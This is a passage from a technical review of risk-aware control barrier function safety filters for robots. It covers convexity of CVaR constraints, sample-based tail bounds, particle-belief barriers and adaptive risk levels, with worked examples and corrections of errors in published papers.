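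A designer can sometimes make the filter's problem convex by choosing the right model. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robot's state by a list of features whose next values are linear in the present features and the command. With a barrier function that is linear in the features, the filter is a convex quadratic program with a unique solution.

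To guarantee that the shortfall below a threshold γ, max{0, γ − c(u)}, is convex, the barrier term c has to be concave. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing* argues that the shortfall is convex whenever c is convex, but with c(u) = u² and γ = 1, the shortfall is 0 at u = ±1 and 1 at u = 0, so it is not convex. The argument still holds when c is linear, because a linear function is both convex and concave.

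Squared distance to an obstacle is probably the most common barrier function that fails the requirement. For example, suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at the origin, a robot is at (−2, 0), and the command is the robot's displacement in one step. With h = ‖p‖² − 1, h is currently 3, and α = 0.5 requires the next position to be at least 1.58 m from the centre. The robot may land at (0, 1.6) or (0, −1.6), but not halfway between them, at the centre of the obstacle. The condition also allows the robot to land on the far side at (2, 0), because it doesn't constrain the path between steps.

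A tangent fixes both problems. A convex function is never below its tangent, so

‖p + u‖² ≥ ‖p‖² + 2p·u.

If the filter uses the right-hand side in place of the left, every command it accepts also satisfies the true condition. With several possible obstacle positions, the inequality holds in each scenario, so it also holds for the CVaR because CVaR is monotone. The robot in the example may then move at most 0.375 m towards the obstacle instead of 0.419 m, and it can no longer jump across.

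In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the command is the robot's acceleration, and the barriers, which are based on squared distance, make the program non-convex. For a plain squared distance, the curvature would hardly matter. With time steps of 0.1 s and at most 3 m/s² on each axis, the command can move the robot by about 2 cm in one step, so replacing the squared distance with its tangent would lower the next score by less than 0.0005 m². But their barrier also enlarges the obstacle when the robot and the obstacle approach each other, which adds another nonlinear term.

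Some tasks are not convex, whatever barrier function is used. For example, if a robot is allowed to be in either of two rooms, its barrier function is the larger of two scores, one for each room, and the maximum of two concave functions is generally not concave.

### Continuous time and Gaussian noise

In continuous time the curvature of h no longer matters. For most robots the velocity of the state has the form f(x) + g(x)u, so the chain rule gives the rate of change of the score as

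ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u).

This is linear in u no matter how curved h is. The barrier condition becomes ḣ ≥ −a₀h, where a₀ is a decay rate per second that corresponds to (1 − α)/Δt for a time step Δt. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding an h whose safe set the robot can stay in with limited motors.

For the robot and the round obstacle, with velocity as the command, the condition is 2p·u ≥ −a₀h. This is the tangent condition again. A limit of 0.375 m in a half-second step is 0.75 m/s, which is the speed the continuous condition gives with a₀ = 1 per second.

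*DiffCVaR* adds noise to the obstacle's velocity, which makes ḣ random. If the noise is Gaussian, ḣ is Gaussian too. Its mean is linear in the command, and its standard deviation σ depends on the positions but not on the command. The CVaR condition is therefore a single linear constraint,

∇h·(f + gu) + a₀h ≥ κσ, with κ = φ(z)/β,

where the gradient term now includes the obstacle's average motion. (For Gaussian mixtures, *DiffCVaR* uses one such constraint per component.) Suppose the obstacle's velocity has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s in each direction. At a distance of 2 m, σ is 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and at β = 0.05 the margin κσ is 1.65. The robot may approach at 0.34 m/s instead of 0.75. A chance constraint at the same level would allow 0.42 m/s, with an equally simple constraint.

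This approach needs noise that acts like an error in velocity. It doesn't cover Brownian motion, which has no velocity and so leaves ḣ undefined. The filter also checks the condition only at sampling instants. *DiffCVaR* assumes that the condition holds between them, which a designer can justify by adding a margin for how much the condition's left side can change before the next instant.

With one linear constraint the filter doesn't need a solver at all. If the constraint is a·u ≥ b, the nearest allowed command is

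u = u_nom + a · max(0, b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖².

*Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives its filter in a closed form of this kind. The formula assumes that a is not zero and that the motors can deliver the result. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) argue that even quadratic programs can be a burden at very high control frequencies. Their filter uses a closed-form expression within a region and checks for when the robot enters a new region.

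Sometimes the noise grows with the command, because a wheel slips more when it turns faster. If the cart's actual step is u(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, then at 2 m with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 it may command a step of at most 1/(1 + 2.063 × 0.2) = 0.71 m. With several command components, the constraint has a linear function of u on the left and κ√(uᵀAu + c) on the right, where A describes how the noise depends on the command. This is a second-order cone constraint, which is convex and can be handled by standard solvers.

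*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* derives this same constraint but calls it non-convex. The second derivative printed in the paper shows that the left side minus the right side is concave, so the allowed set is convex. Because of this mistake, the vehicle controller solves up to ten approximate problems per cycle, each of which may move the command by at most a tenth of its range, and the result is only guaranteed to be a local solution. Solving one convex problem would give the global solution. The paper's final optimization problem also has a plus sign in front of the noise margin, which would relax the constraint as the noise grows. This is presumably a misprint, since the derivation has the correct sign.

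### The wrong tail in the first CVaR barrier paper

A more consequential slip appears in the preprint by Ahmadi and colleagues that introduced CVaR barriers. The text and a figure describe CVaR as the average of the lowest scores, but the formula that follows is

inf over ζ of E[ζ + (h − ζ)₊/β].

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for costs, so applying it to a score averages the best outcomes. In the example with two bad scenarios, the best 5% of outcomes have a margin of at least 10, so this constraint would allow every command.

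The slip also changes the type of problem. The preprint treats a linear model with a linear barrier function, so every hⱼ is linear in the command u. The upper-tail average is then a convex function of u, and requiring a convex function to be large generally gives a non-convex set. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore formulate a difference-of-convex program. Its algorithm replaces the part that makes the problem non-convex with a tangent, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats, and it finds only a local solution. With the lower-tail formula, their linear case is the quadratic program with N slacks given above, so the difference-of-convex program is unnecessary.

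The printed program has another flaw. It makes ζ a free variable, as the lower-tail program does, but the upper-tail formula takes a minimum over ζ. That minimum is at least αh(x) only if the inequality holds for every ζ, whereas the program requires it for only one. A large enough ζ always satisfies the inequality, so the constraint never binds and the program returns the nominal command, subject only to the motor limits.

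The correct formula appears in the 2022 paper by Singletary and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier one:

−inf over ζ of E[ζ + (−h − ζ)₊/β].

Replacing ζ with −ζ turns this into the maximum derived above. *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions*, the journal version of the first paper, was published between the two, in June 2021. Its abstract still says that the controllers come from difference convex programs. The 2024 survey by Akella and colleagues describes the method the same way, although the survey's own CVaR formula is correct because its variable is a cost. Anyone implementing the linear case can skip the difference-of-convex step.

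### Tests on Cassie and a cart-pole

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their filter in a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. A simplified linear model predicts where the body will be after each footstep, and the command is the step length. The disturbance is the difference between this model and the full simulation. They recorded this difference over several hours of simulated walking, enclosed the recorded values in a set with flat sides, and drew equally weighted random samples from that set. The "worst 10%" is therefore the worst 10% of these samples rather than of the footsteps themselves.

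In the main test the robot walks straight at a wall 1 m ahead, and h is the remaining distance. Without a filter it hits the wall. With β = 0.999, where the risk measure is practically the mean, it stops at the wall, but the model error carries it over the limit. With β = 0.1 it stops earlier and stays clear of the wall. Two further tests use β = 0.5. In one, the robot drifts sideways along a slanted wall while walking forward. In the other, it stays between two walls although its reference path is a sine wave.

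The results suggest that the code did not match the printed formula. Averaging the best 10% of scores, as the formula does, would have let the robot come closer to the wall than using the mean would, but the robot stayed farther away.

The reported solve time is "100∼700 steps under 10 seconds" on a laptop. If these are footsteps, each solution took roughly 14 to 100 ms, which is probably fast enough for a filter that acts once per footstep. If they are solver iterations, a single solution could take up to ten seconds, which is far too slow. The joint controllers below the filter run at 1,000 Hz without having to wait for it. Akella and colleagues later showed photographs of the real Cassie following a wavy path under a filter of this kind, with the planning code running on the robot's own computer.

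Singletary and colleagues used a simulated cart-pole, a cart with a pole hinged on top, which must not roll past position zero. Its barrier function is

h = −2a_max p − v² sgn(v),

where p is the position, v the velocity and a_max the assumed maximum acceleration. When the cart moves towards the limit, h ≥ 0 means that it can still brake in time. The noise is approximately normal, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.2 for the four state variables. The nominal controller clearly overshoots the limit. A filter on the mean violates it frequently, and a filter with CVaR at β = 0.01 stays safe for the whole run. One quirk of this h is that it can also be positive past the limit, if the cart is already moving back fast enough, so staying in the safe set is not quite the same as staying behind the line.

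Both papers show individual runs and give no failure rates. The runs show that the filters can work and that a small β keeps the robot farther from the limit. Neither paper compares CVaR with a chance constraint, so it is unclear whether averaging the tail helped or whether any larger margin would have done as well.

The cart-pole filter took about 0.7 ms per solution, fast enough for roughly 1,400 commands a second, even though its h is not concave and it used a general nonlinear solver. The problem is easier than this suggests because the only command is the force on the cart, and in every noise scenario more force towards the limit lowers the next score. By monotonicity, the CVaR falls too, so the allowed forces form a single interval, and a filter could find the end of that interval by bisection.

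## Estimating the risk from samples, beliefs or partial statistics

The scenario program treats its list of disturbances as the true distribution. A real robot has at best a sample of past slips, a rough estimate of where the obstacles are, or a mean and a covariance. The risk it computes is therefore also an estimate, and the error tends to be largest in the tail, where data is scarcest.

### How few samples the tail contains

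An estimate of CVaR at level β from N samples averages the worst βN of them. With β = 0.01 and N = 100, that is one sample, so the estimate is the worst value sampled.

For a standard Gaussian score, the true CVaR at 1% is −2.67. With 100 samples, the estimate is the worst sample, which is −2.51 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and is above the true value in 68% of sample sets. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is the mean of the worst 100, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.05.

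The bias towards optimism extends beyond the Gaussian case. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR is a maximum over a threshold ζ, and the sample estimate maximizes the same expression with a sample average in place of the expectation. The ζ chosen from the samples partly fits their noise, so the estimate is on average at least as high as the true CVaR.

Rare, large slips make the error worse. The cart's wheels slip 0.2 m with probability 8% and 1 m with probability 2%, so the CVaR of the slip at 1% is −1. In 13% of sets of 100 samples, the 1 m slip never appears and the estimate is −0.2. At 2 m from the wall with α = 0.5, the filter would then allow a step of 0.8 m when the correct limit is zero. A filter that keeps using one set has a 13% chance of never accounting for the 1 m slip, while a filter that draws a new set at every step fails to account for it on 13% of steps.

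### A lower bound that holds with stated confidence

A concentration inequality limits how far a sample can stray from the distribution behind it. The one that matters here is named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of a score below any threshold exceeds the share of samples below it by at most

ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2N)).

To be safe, the filter can assume that this missing probability ε sits at the worst possible score, b. The tail of size β then consists of a share ε at b and a share β − ε from the worst samples, which gives

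CVaR_β(X) ≥ (ε/β) b + (1 − ε/β) ĈVaR_{β−ε}(X),

where ĈVaR is the sample estimate. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound of this type, and Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, put it in this readable form. If ε is β or more, the bound is just b and the samples contribute nothing.

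The table shows the largest step that the bound allows the cart to take at 2 m, with β = 0.05, 95% confidence and samples that contain slips in exactly the true proportions. Using the true distribution instead of samples, the largest step would be 0.48 m.

| Samples | Worst slip assumed to be 1 m | Worst slip assumed to be 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 2,400 | 0.08 | −1.92 |
| 15,000 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
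| 60,000 | 0.40 | 0 |

If an engineer cannot rule out a 5 m slip, the bound on CVaR must be much more conservative, even if no such slip occurs in 60,000 samples. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) explain in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that a tiny probability of an extremely bad outcome could make the CVaR arbitrarily large without showing up in the samples. A bound on CVaR therefore needs a known worst value b or some other limit on the tail.

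VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes in the tail are, so bounding it requires no such limit and far fewer samples. The probability that 59 independent samples are all above the 5% VaR is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. The worst of 59 samples is therefore a lower bound on VaR with 95% confidence, while a useful CVaR bound needs about 600 samples. At β = 0.01, VaR needs 299 samples and CVaR needs about 15,000. When Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots with 100 runs each, the VaR bound was quite tight and the CVaR bound somewhat loose.

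The requirement of 15,000 samples comes partly from the inequality, which allows the same error ε across the whole distribution, not just in the tail. An older bound by Brown, which Pariente and Indelman restate for continuous distributions on a known range, has an error proportional to 1/√(βN). At β = 0.01 with 15,000 samples and 95% confidence, it places the true CVaR at most 37% of the range below the estimate, while the bound from the inequality only just starts to depend on the samples. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the range with the CVaR itself, which is smaller, but the CVaR is unknown, so a filter can't use the formula directly.

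All these bounds apply to one controller or command chosen before anyone looks at the samples. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own sample and its own 95% bound. Because the controllers are identical, the best bound simply comes from the most favorable sample, and it may be valid with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. They correct for this by computing each bound at a confidence of 0.95^(1/100), about 99.95%. A filter that searches over commands can have the same problem. The cart does not, because its command only shifts the scores, so one bound on the slip covers every command.

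### Beliefs made of particles

So far the robot has known its present score, and only the next one was random. If the robot is unsure where an obstacle is, its present score is random too. Robots often represent this uncertainty with particles, which are guesses about the obstacle's position. The robot moves the particles according to a motion model and updates them when a measurement arrives.

In *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, Han, Vahs and Tumova compute h for each particle in the cloud and apply the VaR or CVaR bound of Vincent and colleagues to these values. They use the resulting lower bound, h̃, as the barrier function. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When it holds and h̃ is at least zero, the robot is currently safe with probability at least 1 − β according to its belief.

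The filter must then keep h̃ from going negative as the robot and the particles move. The model runs in continuous time with Brownian noise, and the condition is

average rate of change of h̃ ≥ s²/h̃ − γh̃³,

where s² is the variance that the noise adds to h̃ per unit of time and γ is a positive constant. It is linear in the command, so the filter is a quadratic program whose size does not grow with the number of particles. The term s²/h̃ makes the same unlimited demand on the motors near the boundary as the corrected theorem of So, Clark and Fan, and the paper assumes that a suitable command always exists.

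The tests used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a target while an object approached. The belief about the object was an asymmetric mixture of three Gaussians, and no measurements arrived during the run, as might happen in murky water. The results below are from 100 runs per setting, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Particles | VaR: collisions, timeouts | CVaR: collisions, timeouts | Mean: collisions, timeouts |
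|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3, 0 | 0, 9 | 54, 0 |
| 1,000 | 2, 0 | 1, 10 | 70, 0 |
| 5,000 | 1, 0 | 1, 5 | 72, 0 |

Each solution took between 0.7 and 1.6 ms on average. Oddly, the filter on the mean had more collisions when it used more particles, probably because the confidence bound puts a weight of ε on the worst possible score. That weight falls from 8.7% with 200 particles to 1.7% with 5,000, so the filter became less cautious as its estimate of the mean improved.

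For CVaR, the weight on the worst score is ε/β, which is 87% with 200 particles, so the filter's risk estimate depends little on the particles. This may explain some of the timeouts, although there were just as many with 1,000 particles, where the weight is 39%. The comparison also favours VaR, because it uses the same β for both measures and counts all collisions equally.

The bound assumes that the samples are independent and that the robot's position does not depend on them. In the simulation, the filter steers the robot with the same particles for the whole run, so the robot can drift towards places that look safe only because of gaps in the particle cloud. This is the problem of the luckiest controller again, and it means the stated 95% confidence does not strictly apply after the first moment.

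### An unknown number of obstacles

A robot that looks around corners does not know how many obstacles there are. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter whose particles describe all the objects together. The particle weights in any region add up to the expected number of objects there, so the total weight can be 4 or 0.3 rather than always 1.

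Let Λ be the expected number of objects in places that would make the robot unsafe. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that there are none in those places is exp(−Λ). Requiring this to be at least 1 − β gives

Λ ≤ log(1/(1 − β)).

This is a chance constraint and uses neither CVaR nor a confidence bound. For example, if 3,000 particles represent four objects, each has a weight of 4/3,000, and β = 0.01 lets at most seven particles be unsafe. The barrier function discards the seven worst particles and takes a smooth version of the minimum over the others,

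h_b = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κsᵢ),

where sᵢ is the score for particle i. Apart from a constant, this is the entropic risk of the remaining particles with θ = κ. With the κ of 100 used in the tests, and scores in metres, it is at most 9 cm below the true minimum for 8,000 particles.

Between measurements the particles move smoothly, and an ordinary barrier condition keeps h_b from going negative. A measurement can make h_b jump, for instance when an object appears from behind a wall. Han and colleagues therefore run the filter at a stricter level, β − η. Ignoring the smoothing, the original level β still holds after an update if the weight in the unsafe region grows by no more than log(1 + η/(1 − β)). With β = 0.05 and η = 0.04, this is 0.041 of an object. The margin covers small revisions of the belief but not a real object that appears next to the robot. The robot must also return to the stricter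 level before the next measurement, but the controller does not enforce this.

In one simulation, the robot had to keep four moving objects in view. At a level of 0.01 it never lost sight of any of them in 100 runs, and at 0.2 it lost sight of at least one in 5 runs. With filters that reduced each cluster of particles to a single position, it lost sight of at least one object in 49 runs when they used the cluster's mean and in 31 when they used its most heavily weighted particle. This is fairly direct evidence for keeping the whole cloud of particles.

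The obstacle tests are harder to interpret. Across three scenes with 100 runs each, the collision rate was 0 or 1%, compared with 19%, 24% and 64% for a filter that used only the current positions of the points its sensor detected. That filter treated obstacles as stationary, so most of the difference probably comes from predicting their motion. Changing the risk level from 0.05 to 0.15 had almost no effect.

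Han and colleagues also tested the method on a BlueROV, a small underwater robot, in a tank. A sonar measured the surroundings five times a second, cameras supplied the robot's position, and the filter ran at 50 Hz. The robot moved out of the way of a vehicle coming straight at it, while the filter that ignored motion became unsafe. It also kept its distance when an operator steered it towards obstacles at about 0.2 m/s. The results are from single runs, with no failure rates. The theorem does not cover these runs, because the team let the hardware filter violate its condition at a high penalty so that the solver always returned a command in time.

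### When only the mean and covariance are known

Sometimes an engineer knows the mean and covariance of the noise but not its full distribution. Kishida handles this case with the worst-case CVaR, the lowest CVaR of the score over all distributions with that mean and covariance.

For a score that is linear in the noise, a short argument gives the answer. Let the score have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and suppose its worst share β averages μ − c. The other outcomes must then average μ + cβ/(1 − β) to keep the overall mean at μ. These two averages alone contribute a variance of

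βc² + (1 − β)(cβ/(1 − β))² = c²β/(1 − β),

which cannot exceed σ². So c is at most σ√((1 − β)/β). A distribution with just two outcomes, one at each average, reaches this limit, and therefore

worst-case CVaR_β = μ − σ√((1 − β)/β).

| β | Standard deviations subtracted, worst case | Standard deviations subtracted, Gaussian CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 2.06 |
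| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 3.37 |

Not knowing the distribution's shape roughly doubles the margin at moderate values of β. At β = 0.001 it multiplies the margin by more than nine, and few robots could operate with a margin that large.

Suppose the safe set is a half-space, h(x) = q·x + r, and the next state is f(x) + g(x)u + w, where w has mean zero and covariance W. The condition becomes

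q·(f(x) + g(x)u) + r − √((1 − β)/β) √(qᵀWq) ≥ αh(x).

This is one linear constraint on the command, with a margin that can be computed in advance. A safe set with several flat sides needs one such constraint per side. For an ellipsoid, Kishida gives a stricter condition that leads to a semidefinite program, a larger kind of convex problem.

The half-space condition is also exactly the worst-case chance constraint, which requires h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x) with probability at least 1 − β under every distribution with the given mean and covariance. The CVaR condition and the chance constraint agree here because the worst distribution puts its whole tail at a single point, where VaR and CVaR coincide. According to Kishida, they also agree when the next score is convex or quadratic in the disturbance. In these cases, the usual objection that CVaR is too conservative compared with a chance constraint does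 not apply. In other cases, the CVaR condition may be stricter.

Kishida's pendulum simulation used β = 0.3, which looks lenient, yet the filtered runs stayed inside the safe set, while runs with a filter on the mean often left it. The decay factor α = 0.8 explains much of this. When the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, h settles where h = αh + margin, which is five times the margin. (The paper gives the distance as the margin itself.) For the half-space, that is 7.6 standard deviations of the noise in one step, or about 4.6 standard deviations of the fluctuations that build up in h over many steps. The simulated noise was also Gaussian, so the simulation did not test the method's main advantage, which is that it also covers non-Gaussian noise.

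A robot that cannot measure its whole state can get the mean and covariance from a Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for linear systems. Kishida (2023), in *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, does this for models of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. Since the present score is now uncertain as well, the condition applies to the difference between the two scores:

worst-case CVaR_β(h(x⁺) − αh(x)) ≥ 0.

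For a half-space this is again a linear constraint. If the estimate has mean x̄ and covariance S, it reads

q·((A − αI)x̄ + Bu) + (1 − α)r ≥ √((1 − β)/β) √(qᵀ[(A − αI)S(A − αI)ᵀ + W]q).

An error in the position estimate shifts both h(x⁺) and h(x), so much of it cancels in h(x⁺) − αh(x). For a robot like the cart, with A = 1 and α = 0.8, only a fifth of the error remains. Relying on this cancellation is justified only if the present belief is already safe. The predicted belief is then safe too, because the diversification axiom makes the worst-case CVaR of h(x⁺) at least that of h(x⁺) − αh(x) plus α times that of h(x), and both terms are nonnegative. The next measurement can still shift the mean towards the boundary, just as it can make a particle barrier jump.

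In a simulation of a vehicle with a position sensor accurate to 0.3 m, the filter kept the vehicle in the safe region at β = 0.3, while a version that used the mean let it spend most of the run outside. The paper shows one run of each.

### Wrong models, dependent samples and unseen behaviour

A wrong noise model can cause a larger error than a poor choice of risk measure. The cart's slip has a mean of −0.036 m and a standard deviation of 0.148 m. If an engineer assumes the slip is Gaussian, the CVaR at 5% permits a step of 0.66 m from 2 m, compared with 0.48 m under the true distribution. The worst-case formula permits 0.32 m, but it needs an accurate covariance. If the engineer estimates the covariance from 100 samples that happen to contain no long slip, the formula permits about 0.75 m. The Kalman filter has a related weakness. When the noise is not Gaussian, the filter's covariance describes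 the error averaged over all possible measurements, which may be wrong for the latest one.

For sampled bounds, the usual cause is a simulator that differs from reality. Suppose the true chance of a score below any threshold exceeds the simulated chance by at most ℓ. Vincent and colleagues show that replacing ε with ε + ℓ then restores the guarantee for CVaR. This works only if ε + ℓ is less than β, so at β = 0.05 no number of samples can make up for a mismatch of five percentage points. Ignoring the mismatch becomes more dangerous as the sample grows, because the margin ε shrinks. With a mismatch of one percentage point, a bound computed for 95% confidence is guaranteed to hold with only 85% probability for 600 samples and 66% for 2,400.

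Han, Vahs and Tumova print the correction for CVaR as ε − ℓ, which would make the filter less cautious the worse its model is. Their experiment used VaR, where the correction lowers the risk level from β to β − ℓ. The object moved 20% faster than in the robot's model. With 500 particles, the ordinary filter had 11 collisions in 100 runs, and the corrected filter, with ℓ = 0.09, had one. In effect, the corrected filter used the 1% VaR, which here means keeping all but the worst particle safe.

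The theory probably does not cover this success. The value 0.09 was chosen to keep ℓ below 0.1, not estimated from the mismatch. After one second the real object was 21 cm ahead of the predicted one. For a Gaussian belief about an object coming straight at the robot, a shift of that size changes probabilities by at most nine percentage points only if the standard deviation is at least 0.94 m.

Dependence between samples is harder to notice. If an engineer records 2,400 slips on 24 patches of floor, and the wheels behave much the same throughout each patch, the data amounts to about 24 independent samples, which is too few even for the VaR bound at 5%. Particle filters also create dependence, because they regularly delete unlikely particles and copy likely ones. A cloud of 5,000 particles may contain only a few hundred distinct states, but the formula for ε still uses 5,000.

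None of these methods accounts for behaviour that the model never generates, except a correction like ℓ, which requires a guess about how probable that behaviour is. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) plan against sampled futures in which obstacles stand still, move at a slow, constant or fast speed, yield or behave aggressively. The robot learns which of these models fits best but cannot add a new one, so an obstacle that doubles back probably fits none of them. In simulated bottlenecks, the planner reached its goal in all 60 runs. A version that replaced CVaR with the mean failed once, so the choice of risk measure hardly mattered there. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for navigation among moving obstacles, established planners that do not use CVaR performed better.

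## Setting the risk level and keeping the filter solvable in crowds

A filter can enforce its condition only if some command meets it. In a crowd there may be no such command, because every nearby obstacle rules out some of the commands the motors can carry out. A small β makes this happen sooner, while a large β keeps commands available but lets the robot come so close to obstacles that it has no room left when one turns towards it.

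### How the permitted set changes with β

The permitted set at state x is

𝒰_β(x) = { u within the motor limits : CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) }.

As β rises, this set can gain commands but not lose any. A larger β adds milder outcomes to the tail average, so each command's CVaR stays the same or increases.

Suppose the cart whose wheels slip 0.2 m with probability 8% and 1 m with probability 2% can back away by at most 0.3 m per step. The table gives the largest permitted step towards the wall when α = 0.5.

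| Distance to the wall | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 1 (mean) | Smallest β with a permitted command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 | 0.48 | 0.96 | any |
| 1.04 m | none | 0 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| 0.4 m | none | none | 0.16 | 5.3% |
| 0.04 m | none | none | −0.02 | 11% |

If the nominal controller keeps driving the cart toward the wall, the 5% filter holds it 1.04 m from the wall. One long slip then takes the cart to 0.04 m, where no command satisfies the filter's constraint. The filter on the mean always has a solution, but it lets the cart settle 7 cm from the wall, where even a short slip causes a collision.

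### Taking the smallest workable risk level

Wang and colleagues let β vary. At each step their filter uses

βₖ = the smallest β in (0, β_u] for which 𝒰_β(xₖ) is not empty,

where β_u is a ceiling set by the designer. In practice they test a list of candidate levels in parallel. Because the permitted set only grows with β, bisection would also work, and would need about seven tests for a hundred candidates.

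The proof that the ceiling's guarantee survives is short. Since βₖ ≤ β_u and CVaR never falls as β rises,

CVaR_{β_u}(h(xₖ₊₁)) ≥ CVaR_{βₖ}(h(xₖ₊₁)) ≥ αh(xₖ).

The robot therefore meets the ordinary condition at level β_u at every step, so the theorem about nested CVaR applies, but only at that upper limit. The experiments set β_u to 0.5. By the usual conversion, (1 − β)ᴷ, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps, or one second, is then only 0.1%.

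Wang and colleagues describe the rule as accepting the minimum necessary risk, meaning the least risk at which a permitted command exists. That can be too little for the cart to do its job. At 2 m from the wall the cart has permitted commands at every β, so the rule selects the lowest candidate, which treats the 1 m slip as certain. The cart then stops at 2 m. If its task is to reach a shelf 1.5 m from the wall, it never gets there, although a fixed β of 5% would allow it.

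At shorter distances, the nominal controller has no influence on the command under this rule. CVaR varies continuously with β, so at the smallest workable level the best available command only just passes and every worse one fails. For the cart at 0.4 m, that command is full reverse. A coarse list of candidate β values leaves a little more freedom, because the filter rounds β up to the next entry.

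Sometimes no command satisfies the condition even at the ceiling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, which violates the theorem's assumption that a suitable command exists at every state. They count such a run as a failure and specify no fallback. The deployed version of *DiffCVaR* adds slack variables, which let the solver break the condition when no command satisfies it. The robot then always gets a command, but the guarantee doesn't hold for that step. Another option is to apply the command with the highest CVaR at the ceiling, which for the cart is again full reverse.

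### Enlarging obstacles that approach

A filter that looks one step ahead tends to react late. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarge obstacles that are closing in. If p is the robot's position, p_o the obstacle's and R the required distance, the plain score and the enlarged one are

h_D = ‖p − p_o‖² − R² and h_Z = ‖p − p_o‖² − (1 + Δ)R².

The factor Δ lies between 0 and 1, and is zero when the robot and the obstacle are moving apart and positive when they are approaching each other. At Δ = 1 the obstacle's effective radius R is 41% larger, so the robot turns earlier. The extra radius has little effect far from the obstacle, which is the advantage over filters based on collision cones, which restrict the robot's direction of travel at any distance.

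The enlarged zone is stricter than the real one, and Wang and colleagues use the difference to justify a higher ceiling on β. They treat the enlargement as a fixed shift, so that translation invariance gives

CVaR_β(h_Z⁺) = CVaR_β(h_D⁺) − Δ⁺R²,

where the plus sign marks values at the next step. The condition on h_Z then becomes

CVaR_β(h_D⁺) ≥ αh_D + (Δ⁺ − αΔ)R².

When the last term is positive, it is a margin beyond what the plain condition requires. The raised ceiling β̄ is meant to use up exactly this margin, which means solving

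CVaR_β̄(h_D⁺) = CVaR_{β_u}(h_D⁺) + (Δ⁺ − αΔ)R².

The paper prints this equation with h_Z⁺ on the left, which would overstate the margin by Δ⁺R².

Even the corrected equation does not preserve the guarantee. Δ⁺ is random because it depends on the obstacle's next position relative to the robot, and translation invariance applies only to constants. Δ⁺ can be zero in the very outcomes where the obstacle is nearest, because an obstacle that has drawn level with the robot is no longer approaching.

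A stylized example has R = 1 m, α = 0.5 and a promised β_u of 10%. The robot is on the edge of the enlarged zone, with Δ = 0.6, h_D = 0.6 and h_Z = 0. One command leads to these outcomes:

| Next position of the obstacle | Probability | h_D⁺ | Δ⁺ | h_Z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still approaching | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Drawn level | 20% | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

If the fixed shift is the average enlargement of 0.64, the corrected equation gives a raised ceiling of 27%. At β = 25%, the CVaR of h_Z⁺ is (0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 0.4)/0.25 = 0, which meets the condition. So the filter may choose this command, which brings the robot too close with probability 20%, twice what the original ceiling allows.

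The error was probably small in the published tests, where the position noise was about 5 cm and Δ⁺ would have varied little. A designer can easily avoid it by using the enlarged zone without raising the ceiling on β. This is safe because Δ is never negative, so h_Z is never above h_D, and by monotonicity any risk guarantee for h_Z carries over to h_D at the same β. *DiffCVaR* does this with an extra radius that it fixes before the obstacle moves. The shift is therefore constant over the step, and the filter doesn't use it to justify a larger β.

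### The crowd experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 12 m by 12 m space. The obstacles avoided each other but ignored the robot, with top speeds between 0.3 and 1.2 m/s along each axis. The robot had a sensing range of 5 m, and its nominal controller only steered it toward the goal. The filter represented each obstacle's next position by 20 samples. If the samples have equal weights, the risk measure depends only on the worst one for any β up to 5%.

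The main comparison used 120 configurations of five obstacles, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 m. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal and the filter had a permitted command at every step.

| Filter | Success | Command available throughout | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β, enlarged zone | 91.7% | 100% | 5.8% |
| Fixed β = 0.01, plain distance | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
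| Fixed β = 0.99, plain distance | 57.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Collision cone, worst-case noise | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Collision cone, noise ignored | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0% |

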